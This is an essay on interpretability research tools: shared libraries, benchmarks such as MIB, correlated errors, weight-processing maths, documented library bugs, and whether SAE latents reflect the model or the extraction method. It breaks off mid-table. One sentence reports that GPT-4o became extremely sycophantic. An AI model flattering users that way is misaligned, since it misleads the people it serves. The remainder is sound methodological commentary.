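One objection to this view is that every science studies what it can measure. Astronomers could not study the moons of Jupiter before they had telescopes. *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a blog post about physics, adds that scientists differ from the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because they build technology. Someone who needs night-vision goggles to search the park may do well to develop them where there is light. On this argument, a researcher who studies name repetition in GPT-2 small is testing methods for later use on harder problems.

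Concentrating on a few tools also has advantages. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, calls the hardware lottery double-edged, because progress can be faster when many people work on whatever is feasible now. Gigerenzer likewise warns against dismissing a theory because it came from a tool, and signal detection theory is a good example of a fruitful one. Kaplan objected that pushing one technique as far as it will go leads to others being "denied the name of science", but didn't object to the pushing itself.

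Kaplan's criterion is a good start, but a field can also go wrong without anyone being so dismissive. Researchers can reasonably trace circuits for one-word answers in a small model and describe them as such. They overreach if they conclude that they know how language models recall facts, because they are assuming that their tool covers the whole subject. The argument about night-vision goggles also holds only if somebody eventually takes them to the park. A group that defends its work on easy cases as preparation should be able to name the hard case and the result that would justify trying it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction by choosing more of its problems for their practical importance.

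It also matters why the alternatives lost support. As oncogene research grew, the US National Cancer Institute cut its spending on chemotherapy research by about 30 per cent over six years. Its director, Vincent DeVita, said that the reasons were scientific and that some of the work was no longer necessary. If so, the field narrowed as it should after disappointing results. But DeVita also expected other work to end because the institute's budget was unlikely to grow, and research that ends for this reason may have been sound. Interpretability researchers could likewise ask whether anyone fairly tested the methods that few people now use, or whether SAEs just came with better software.

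## The view that shared tools make the research more reliable

Defenders of shared tools argue that without a public library, a few companies would have good tools that outsiders could not examine, and everyone else would write private scripts. Neel Nanda modelled the core features of TransformerLens, one such library, on Garcon, Anthropic's in-house software for inspecting models.

### Bugs in private code

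Usually only the person who wrote a private script tests it, and light testing misses a lot. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 each failed less than 1 per cent of the time. Two hundred tests can easily miss faults this rare, since a program that fails on one input in a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of passing them all.

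Users of a popular library run it on far more inputs than its author could, and one bug fix reaches every user. The author can also prevent a common mistake for everyone. For example, TransformerLens has a function that removes hooks automatically at the end of a run, so users don't have to remember to do it.

But using software is not the same as testing it. Knight and Leveson found the rare faults by comparing every output with that of a reference program that had already gone through several million test cases. Library users seldom have a reference, so they notice a crash or an absurd number but can miss a wrong number that looks plausible. This is how the change to Llama and Qwen layers that Dumas reported could affect so many experiments. A better argument for shared tools is that sharing makes thorough tests worth writing. Few people would write them for a script they plan to use once,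 but the checks that nnterp runs when it loads a model serve all its users.

### Quick checks and exact replication

Nanda designed TransformerLens so that researchers would see the result of an experiment as soon as possible after thinking of it. This lets them quickly test other explanations for what a model does. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears early in an article and a model later completes "Michael" with "Jordan". The model may be copying from the earlier passage, or it may have memorised the name in training. In the TransformerLens notebook, Nanda tells these explanations apart by giving GPT-2 small a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. The model can't have memorised a random sequence, but its predictions go from terrible to very good when the sequence repeats. A short hook then finds the induction heads, which attend 49 positions back, to the token that followed the current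 token's first occurrence.

Nanda was thinking more about exploration than verification, and wrote that research should "feel like play". Speed helps with both, but it also lets a researcher run twenty analyses and report the one that looks best.

Interpretability also lends itself to replication. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. Researchers can all download the same GPT-2 small weights, while biologists have to work with animals that differ from one another. Common software lets researchers share the rest of the experiment too. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues released the code for NNsight, NDIF and their own experiments.

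The statistician David Donoho credits some of the rapid progress in AI to shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023), a Statistical Modeling blog post about his argument, contrasts this way of working with the unreplicable research that did so much damage in social psychology. Researchers who can easily rerun an analysis can start improving it the same day.

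But an exact rerun repeats the original's mistakes, so evidence from outside the tool is stronger. Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. A finding that existed only in the analysis software would hardly have done that. Potts concedes that AI safety has no comparable success. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals contributed to the remedy. Potts also wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", so the essay is not an argument for standardisation.

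### A common benchmark

Shared code alone doesn't show which method works best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that researchers typically tested a new method on one or two tasks and models, with metrics they chose themselves. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives everyone the same models, prompts and metrics. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and part of the test data is private.

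For circuits, the scores start from a quantity called faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a logit difference, as in Nanda's patching experiment, and "empty" is the model with every component replaced by its value on another prompt. If f is 1, the circuit gives the same logit difference in favour of the right answer as the full model. Researchers had used faithfulness both to find the parts that help the model answer correctly and to test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its flaws. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute a separate score for each aim. Both scores use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, so that no result depends on one threshold. The performance score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and the distance score is the area between that curve and 1.

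On IOI in GPT-2 small, the field's favourite example, random circuits had a distance score of 0.75, where lower is better. Circuits from EAP-IG, the automated method that is sensitive to paraphrased prompts, scored 0.03. Exact patching, which tests every connection separately and takes much longer, scored 0.02, so anyone who tested only on this example would have called it the best method. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the same task, and measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, but exact patching scored only 0.28. The researchers suspect that they ran exact patching on too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time misses how they work together.

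The benchmark's second part tests claims that certain features represent a concept, such as the answer to a question. A researcher patches in the features' values from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, this worked 70 per cent of the time with latents from Gemma Scope and 82 per cent with plain entries of the activation, averaged over layers. Directions trained for the purpose reached 88 per cent. Across the benchmark, SAE latents were generally no better than the plain entries.

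This is good evidence that standardisation can correct fashions as well as spread them, because a common test revealed weaknesses in the field's most popular shared tool. But the test requires someone to name the concept in advance, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody had thought of.

Other researchers could then try to beat the published scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods. On IOI in a small Qwen model, this raised the performance score from 1.63, the best earlier result, to 1.88. (A circuit can score above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.) Another team noticed that EAP-IG often gave the same connection a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score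 on another, and improved its circuits by dropping such connections. But only three teams entered the circuit track, and only one entered the features track. The team that dropped unstable connections included Yaniv Nikankin, who had also worked on MIB.

Benchmarks also have defaults. MIB tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from another prompt, and methods that make the same replacement when searching for circuits did best. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search resembles the test, but it means a high score partly reflects agreement with the designers' choice of test. They also warn that people who keep studying the same tasks may improve only on those tasks, so they included two that researchers had rarely or never analysed.

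### Three reports from one tool

Many groups have reproduced findings with the same software. The value of their agreement depends on whether they could all have made the same mistake.

Take some invented numbers. A finding has a probability of 0.3 of being true before anyone tests it. A lab reports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one report, the probability that it is true is

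0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

If three labs report the finding and their errors are independent, the probability rises to

0.3 × 0.9³ / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.975

Now suppose the labs share a tool, and the tool alone determines what they report. Once one lab reports the finding, the others are certain to report it too, so their reports add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.66.

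Real cases lie in between. The last column of the table assumes a 10 per cent chance that the tool determines every report and a 90 per cent chance that the labs err independently.

| Reports, all positive | Independent errors | Tool determines all | 10% chance that tool determines all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Even this small risk triples the chance that a finding with three reports is false, from 2.5 to about 8 per cent. In the last column, ten reports are slightly weaker evidence than three. Ten independent labs would all detect a true finding only about 35 per cent of the time, so when all ten report it, the tool becomes a more likely explanation for their agreement.

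Sharing a tool can still be the better choice. If careful testing reduced a shared tool's rate of false reports from 0.2 to 0.01, one report from it would raise the probability to about 0.975, as much as three independent reports from tools with the higher rate.

### What counts as independent

Philosophers of science call a result robust when different ways of reaching it agree. The biologist Richard Levins relied on this idea because every mathematical model of a population leaves something out. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently and trusting the conclusions they share.

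Agreement between models supports a conclusion only if their false assumptions are independent. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a case involving group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models implied that group selection rarely matters. Then the biologist Michael Wade found in experiments on flour beetles that it could overpower selection between individuals. Wade re-examined the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions and five models made all five, although some of the modellers were sympathetic to the idea of group selection.

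Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state the condition exactly: the reports must be independent of each other both when the finding is true and when it is false. In the example above, one report is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the finding is true as if it is false, so three reports that meet the condition are together 4.5³, or about 91, times as likely. A step that all the reports depend on can break this condition. In 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another, but all six came from material purified in the same way. Critics replied that the material could contain up to 5 per cent protein without the chemical tests detecting it. Avery's group turned out to be right, which shows that a conclusion can be true even when a common weak point makes the agreement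 behind it less informative.

Not all sharing matters. Stegenga and Menon don't object to methods that all rely on wave optics, because nobody seriously doubts the theory. Two interpretability groups likewise lose almost nothing by using the same code for matrix multiplication, but they lose much more by using the same SAE, because researchers disagree about whether its latents are real features of the model.

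Private tools would not guarantee independence either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students worked separately to write 27 programs, but the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On some inputs, eight failed together. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of a program, now that language models write code cheaply. Interpretability groups could have a language model write a second library, though two versions from the same model may well contain the same mistakes.

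Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that scientific models can't feasibly have the kind of independence that one prominent defence of Levins's strategy requires. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach offers a more practical standard, under which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the existing results. Repeating a TransformerLens experiment in NNsight can rule out a bug in TransformerLens, but not an artifact of the SAE if both runs use the same one.

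### Four questions of fact

Whether shared tools do more good than harm therefore depends on which parts are sound. The three views give different answers to four questions:

1. **Does a library's version of a model match the original?** If it does, sharing the library costs little and saves everyone from writing their own bugs. If it doesn't, every group that uses it inherits the same error.
2. **Do extracted features belong to the model or to the extraction method?** If the method would produce similar features from a model that had learned nothing, groups that find the same features have learned about the method.
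3. **How far do analysis settings decide which circuit a researcher finds?** The less they matter, the safer it is for everyone to use the same defaults.
4. **Has the supply of tools narrowed what researchers study?** Even tools that are sound on the other three counts could do this.

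## Does a library's version of a model match the original?

For well-studied models such as GPT-2, a library's version normally makes the same predictions as the original. Its internal values can still differ, partly because TransformerLens changes them by design and partly because people make mistakes when copying or instrumenting a model.

"Original" here means Hugging Face's code running the developer's weights. For GPT-2, that code is a port of OpenAI's program, so comparing a library's version with it can't reveal errors in the port.

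### What weight processing does

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens ran models in its own code and processed their weights on loading. The reference page for the old loader, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists four processing steps that were on by default.

The first concerns LayerNorm, a normalisation that GPT-2 applies whenever an attention layer or MLP reads the residual stream. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it turns a vector x into y as follows:

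c = x − mean(x)

n = c / √mean(c²)

y = n ⊙ w + b

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the model learned w and b in training. The layer then multiplies y by a weight matrix W and adds a bias β. Writing diag(w)W for the matrix W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of w, the result is

yW + β = (n ⊙ w + b)W + β = n(diag(w)W) + (bW + β)

A layer with the weights W_eff = diag(w)W and the bias b_eff = β + bW therefore gets the same result directly from n. This is called folding. With folded weights, researchers don't have to combine two sets of weights to find out what a neuron responds to.

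The second step, centring, works because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Adding the same number to every entry of x doesn't change c, so it doesn't affect what any later layer computes. TransformerLens therefore subtracts the mean from every vector that the model's weights write to the residual stream.

The third step does something similar to the logits. The model converts logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

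pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor. The logits (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) both give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The library shifts the output weights so that the logits always average zero.

The last step moves a constant out of the attention heads. A head averages value vectors vₛ from earlier positions, using weights aₛ that sum to 1, and multiplies the average by a matrix W_O. If each value vector includes a fixed bias b_V, the head's output is

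Σₛ aₛ(vₛ + b_V)W_O = (Σₛ aₛvₛ)W_O + b_V W_O

The last term is the same for every text, so TransformerLens adds it to the bias of the whole attention layer instead.

| Step | What changes inside the model | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | Normalised activations, which no longer include w and b | Neuron activations and attention weights |
| Centring what layers write | Residual stream and layer outputs | Everything computed after the next LayerNorm |
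| Centring the logits | Individual logits | Probabilities and differences between logits |
| Folding value biases | Value vectors and the outputs of single heads | Output of the whole attention layer |

### Same predictions, different measurements

Suppose a residual stream has only three entries and contains the vector (4, 1, 1). Centring subtracts the mean, 2, from each entry, which gives (2, −1, −1). Before applying w and b, LayerNorm turns both vectors into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), so every later layer receives the same input and the model makes the same prediction.

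If a researcher measures how far the activation points along (1, 1, 1)/√3, the result is 6/√3, or about 3.46, for the original vector and 0 for the centred one. A researcher with the original weights might report a strong signal, while another with the processed weights would find nothing. Both would have measured correctly. The signal is present in the original activation, but the model can't use it, so the processed version is better for studying what the model uses and the raw version for studying what it stores.

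The same intervention can also have different effects on the two versions, even though the untouched models agree on every text. Silencing a head by setting its value vectors to zero in the original weights also removes the constant b_V W_O. With processed weights, that constant is part of the layer's bias, so it remains. A result such as the loss of 5.453 that Nanda got by silencing a head in GPT-2 small may therefore change when somebody repeats the experiment on the original weights. Activation patching between two runs avoids this problem because the constant is present in both runs, and copying a value vector from one to the other doesn't change the constant's contribution. The shift in logits doesn't affect Nanda's patching scores either, because they use the difference between the logits of "John" and "Mary".

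Some analyses work only with processed weights. A common one, direct logit attribution, multiplies a part of the residual stream by the output weights for a word to measure how much that part raises the word's logit. For example, if the normalised vector is (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), the output weights are (1, 1, 0), and the final LayerNorm has w = (0.5, 2, 1) and b = 0, the correct contribution is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71. A researcher who forgets w gets 1.41 − 0.71 = +0.71, so a component that suppresses the word appears to promote it. Folding prevents this mistake by building w into the output weights.

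### When the match is only approximate

The derivations above are mathematically exact, but a computer rounds after every operation. The processed model computes different intermediate numbers from the original, so rounding can make their outputs differ. In 32-bit arithmetic the differences are usually negligible. However, many researchers save memory by loading large models in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant digits. The old loader logs a warning if someone folds LayerNorm in such a format.

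Centring also requires a model that subtracts the mean. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which only divides by √mean(x²), so centring would change what they compute. For example, centring (4, 1, 1) gives (2, −1, −1), but RMSNorm turns the first into (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) and the second into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). Folding w is still safe in these models. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, developers should turn off the centring and the bias step when they fold RMSNorm.

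Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, where each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one runs, and the two may produce very different outputs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half-precision tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 compared with the default model. A shift of 0.002 in the difference between two logits changes the ratio of their probabilities by only 0.2 per cent, but a standard deviation over many logits does not show how large the error becomes on the rare tokens where the experts switch. The page recommends using the raw weights or a more precise number format.

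The old loader skips folding for mixture-of-experts models. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* reports that one test run executed 66 per cent of the lines in the loader's file. The run never loaded a mixture-of-experts model with folding requested, and it never folded weights in a 16-bit format. It would not have caught a mistake in either case, though other tests may have covered both.

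### Running an SAE on the other version

SAEs are sensitive to this choice because researchers train them on activations from one version of a model and may run them on another. Suppose that a group trained an SAE on centred activations and somebody applies it to raw ones. Each raw activation equals the centred one plus its mean m in every entry. The input to latent i then changes by

m Σⱼ(W_enc)ᵢⱼ

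or m times the sum of that latent's encoder weights. The SAE never encountered such a shift in training, so nothing in training taught it what to do with one. Some latents may switch on for no good reason and others may fall silent. In the other direction, an SAE that learned to use the mean will miss it when it runs on centred activations.

The usual quality measures can be confusing here. Even if an SAE trained on centred activations reconstructed (2, −1, −1) perfectly, its squared error on the raw vector (4, 1, 1) would be 12, two thirds of the vector's squared length of 18. Yet putting this reconstruction back into the model would still give the right prediction, because the next LayerNorm removes the missing part. So the reconstruction error can be large without harming the predictions, even when the list of active latents is wrong. For a model with LayerNorm, subtracting the mean before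 running the SAE solves the problem.

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says it is often best to train with centring off, but does not explain why. SAELens also stores the training settings, including the model-loading options, with the SAE, so a careful user can look them up. Gemma Scope's SAEs should not have this problem, because Gemma uses RMSNorm and its residual stream should not be centred.

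### Mistakes in the copies

Weight processing changes a model in ways that the documentation describes. Programming errors are harder to detect, and TransformerLens' own records contain several.

According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.3.0 of the library added Gemma 2 2B. The next version updated the attention scale for Gemma 2, which is the number a head divides its scores by before turning them into weights. A wrong scale makes attention too concentrated or too spread out in every layer it affects, without causing a crash. Similarly, version 2.8.0 added settings for Llama 3.1, and version 2.8.1 corrected the model's rotary base, which controls how attention depends on the distance between tokens. Version 2.8.1 also included a tool for comparing a model's logits with a reference. According to later release notes, some models had moved "closer to how they behave in Transformers",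 Hugging Face's library, and version 2.15.1 fixed the position encoding of Llama models again.

Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* shows that by early 2025 the project had a label for such reports, "implementation-inaccuracy". One open report raised the question of whether the library had Gemma 2's local and global attention layers in the wrong order. Gemma 2 alternates between global layers, which can attend to the whole text, and local layers, which can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. If the report was right, comparing outputs on short prompts would not have revealed the error, because both kinds of layer can attend to all of a short prompt, but experiments on long documents could have gone wrong.

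Other errors are obvious. One TransformerLens user reported that two Qwen chat models, running on a Mac, answered "Hello!" with gibberish. The smaller one mostly repeated two or three Chinese characters. Researchers are unlikely to publish a circuit from a model that is visibly broken. A slightly wrong attention scale is more likely to affect published results because the model still writes sensible text.

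A library can load a model correctly but give it different input. By default, TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every prompt, because attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing else to attend to, and information about the word there is lost. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer adds no such token. A researcher who compares the two libraries without noticing this will find that the activations differ and every word has moved by one position, even if the models are identical. TransformerLens has since turned the BOS token off by default for Bloom and Qwen models, so the same script can give different results before and after an update.

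### What version 3.0 changed

Jonah Larson took over as the main maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April. Larson says the new version abandons the old design because adding each new architecture took a lot of work and any difference from Hugging Face's version was "a latent source of bugs". The new loader, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own code. A small adapter for each architecture identifies the attention layer, the MLP and other parts of that code, and attaches hook points with uniform names.

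TransformerLens' migration guide calls the switch to optional weight processing "the biggest behavioral change" and says that one extra command, enable_compatibility_mode, restores the old defaults. The release also added tests that compare each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model, and anyone who contributes an adapter has to run them. These tests assume a transformer's structure, so they don't yet cover state-space models. The project page says that separate tests check the adapters for Mamba, a family of state-space models.

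These changes remove the main source of copying errors, but switching to the bridge creates a new risk. The old hook names still work, to make migration easy, so a script from 2024 may run without an error and return raw activations where its author expected processed ones. The risk is clearest in direct logit attribution, where a script that relied on folding will now omit w and can get the sign of a contribution wrong, as in the example above. The migration guide includes a specific warning about this analysis.

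The output tests are also less informative than they were. When TransformerLens had its own copy of a model, matching logits were good evidence that the copy was correct. The bridge runs the original code, so the logits will almost always match, even if an adapter has attached a hook to the wrong activation. For a wrapped model, checking that each hook name refers to the activation the user expects is harder than checking that the outputs match.

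A researcher at Apollo Research dealt with LayerNorm more drastically, by gradually removing it completely while fine-tuning GPT-2 small. The resulting model had a loss of 3.014 on web text, against 2.989 for a version fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm intact. It is easier to analyse and almost as good at predicting text, but unlike a processed model, it is a different network with new weights. Anyone who finds a circuit in it has to check separately whether GPT-2 has the same one.

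### Wrapped models can break too

A library that wraps someone else's code can go wrong when that code changes. For example, Dumas reported that Hugging Face changed its Llama and Qwen layers in version 4.54.

Researchers' code used output[0], the first item of a layer's output, to get the whole batch, but after the change this returned only the first text in the batch. Suppose a steering experiment adds a vector to output[0] while the model processes 32 prompts at once. It would steer all 32 prompts under the old version but only the first under the new one. If every prompt responded equally, the average effect would fall to one thirty-second of its true size, and the researcher might conclude that the vector does little. Python would not raise an error, because the instruction is valid in both versions.

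Dumas says that nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. One test checks that the outputs of a model's parts have the expected shapes. nnterp's commands for reading a layer also return the activation whether or not Hugging Face has put it in a tuple. A researcher with a private script built on NNsight had neither protection unless they added it themselves.

Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle errors may get past them. For example, a test that attention weights sum to 1 would still pass if nnterp returned the weights of the wrong layer. Access to these weights is especially fragile because nnterp has to find them by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, and Hugging Face can rename it at any time.

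### A hook in the wrong place

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a study of whether small open models plan their rhymes in advance, has an appendix that documents faults in the study's software unusually well. Éric Jacopin wrote the software independently of TransformerLens and NNsight.

The most serious one involved a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Its developers had trained it to read the residual stream just before the MLP. Jacopin's earlier code gave it the residual stream just after the MLP. Both are vectors of the same length, so the program ran normally, and three latents for rhyming words appeared to be active at the end of the prompt in Gemma 2 2B:

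| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read after the MLP (wrong) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Read before the MLP (correct) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All the reported activity was an artifact. It had supported the false conclusion that these latents were active, and Jacopin added a correction to the earlier paper.

Two kinds of check could not have detected the fault. Jacopin had validated the directions that the latents write to the model, but those directions do not depend on where the encoder reads. The transcoder code also matched Circuit Tracer on all 90 top latents compared, with a relative error of about one in a million. This agreement shows that the code computes the right function, but the function still gives wrong results if another part of the program passes it the wrong activation.

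Testing the transcoder on the task it was trained for, predicting the MLP's output, exposed the error. Given the activation before the MLP at layer 25, its prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Given the activation after the MLP, its prediction was worse than guessing zero. Anyone who uses a downloaded SAE or transcoder can run this check in very little time.

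The other faults were smaller. On Qwen3, a wrong assumption about the BOS token made the code measure the probability of "self" when Jacopin wanted "myself". An older set of files recorded a baseline probability for Gemma off by a factor of about 50, which would distort any effect expressed as a multiple of the baseline. A main result fell from 0.777 to 0.687 because the software that ran the model had changed, even though the weights were identical. That drop would not reverse many conclusions, but it is larger than some differences that papers report between methods.

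Jacopin also ran tests that should leave the model's output unchanged. One replaced an activation with itself, and in all 42 runs no probability moved by more than 0.000000014. Another replaced an activation with an identical one from another prompt. An earlier version of the program failed this second test, which led Jacopin to a defect.

We can't tell from one researcher's errors whether private code is worse than shared code. But as far as anyone knows, Jacopin's errors affected only Jacopin's papers, whereas the Hugging Face change affected many experiments.

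### How many published results are affected?

Documented errors show that some library versions of models did not match the originals, but nobody appears to have counted how many researchers used the faulty versions. The errors also don't show whether a correct version would have changed those researchers' conclusions.

The risk probably varies between studies. Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2 small. The processing steps are exact for that model apart from rounding, and thousands of people have run TransformerLens' copy of it, so findings on it that rest on patching and logit differences are likely to hold. Results on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 from the weeks after TransformerLens first supported them deserve more suspicion, as do results from hand-written hooks on Llama and Qwen after the change in Hugging Face's version 4.54.

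An audit of a random sample of papers with public code could settle much of this. The auditors would recreate each paper's software, including the exact library versions, number format and BOS setting, and check that the original code still produces the published result. They would then repeat the analysis on Hugging Face's version of the model, once with the raw weights and once with the paper's processing. If only the raw version gave a different result, the finding would depend on processing. If both differed from the published result, the cause would more likely be an error in the library's copy or in a hook.

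To pass a paper, the auditors would have to compare the activations it relied on and then check whether its conclusion still holds. Matching logits would not be enough, as the vector (4, 1, 1) shows. A claim might still hold after a change from 0.777 to 0.687, but not after a change from 0.98 to 0.

The audit need not be large. If the auditors reran 60 randomly chosen papers and found no changed conclusions, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one paper in twenty was affected. A second sample of papers that used the versions with known errors would show how much damage those errors did. The auditors could not check papers without public code or a record of their software versions, and those may well be the ones with the most mistakes.

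## Do extracted features belong to the model or to the extraction method?

Even when a library reproduces a model exactly, the latents an SAE extracts from it may not reflect anything the model learned. Suppose a latent is active on words such as "small" and "tiny" and is labeled "adjectives of size". The model may have learned a concept of size that it uses to predict text. The latent may instead reflect the text itself, because a common word enters the network as the same vector every time, and even an untrained network passes on traces of that vector. Or the SAE may have created the grouping because doing so lowered the SAE's training loss.

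The usual quality scores are poor at distinguishing features that belong to the model from those created by the extraction method. More careful experiments suggest that many latents contain information the model uses, but that the SAE largely determines how that information is divided among latents.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. For one version, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. For another, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. A third was the model as its developers initialised it, before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

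They then used a language model to describe 100 latents from each SAE and score the descriptions. Latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and only the control did much worse. The score also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1b, SAEs with 1/32 of the usual number of latents reconstructed activations clearly worse, but their latents were about as easy to describe.

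The control suggests that latents in the random networks mostly detect word vectors, the same information that let probes succeed on an untrained BERT. Heap and colleagues also give a more general argument. If an activation x is a combination Dz of a few directions, where z is a mostly empty list, a random layer that multiplies it by W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is the same and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still find a sparse description. Random MLPs, which aren't purely linear, even seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this added sparsity matters more than the sparsity already in the inputs.

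They suspected that the trained models' latents were more abstract, and measured this by how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t in the latent's top examples, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but mostly stayed low in the random ones. One random network had a latent whose top passages mentioned Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described these names as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

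The control also had latents with high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But in the largest model, only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for something the model learned, but they can't be identified from the average score.

The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The version at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and says that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. The experiment supports only the revised claim, because similar average scores don't imply similar latents.

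### Planted features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. This gave the SAEs an advantage, since nobody knows the right numbers for a real model.

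In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three SAEs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. Yet all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

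In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. This is partly because learning the rarer half of the features barely reduces an SAE's loss. With the frequencies in this test, that half accounts for less than 1 per cent of all activity, while the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent.

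The artificial data are both easier and harder than real activations. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the artificial features occur independently, whereas real ones are correlated. But the artificial features are more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions, compared with the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions that the same researchers used for Gemma. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, so the ranking doesn't depend on one set of artificial data. The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, but not how often this happens in a language model.

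### Frozen dictionaries

Heap and colleagues randomised the model and trained the SAE normally. In their experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted learning in parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder, which decides when each latent is active. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

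Across these baselines, the best result on each measure was close to that of a fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The last measure tests whether swapping latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while still believing that Parisians speak French. No single baseline achieved all three results, as the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

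| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
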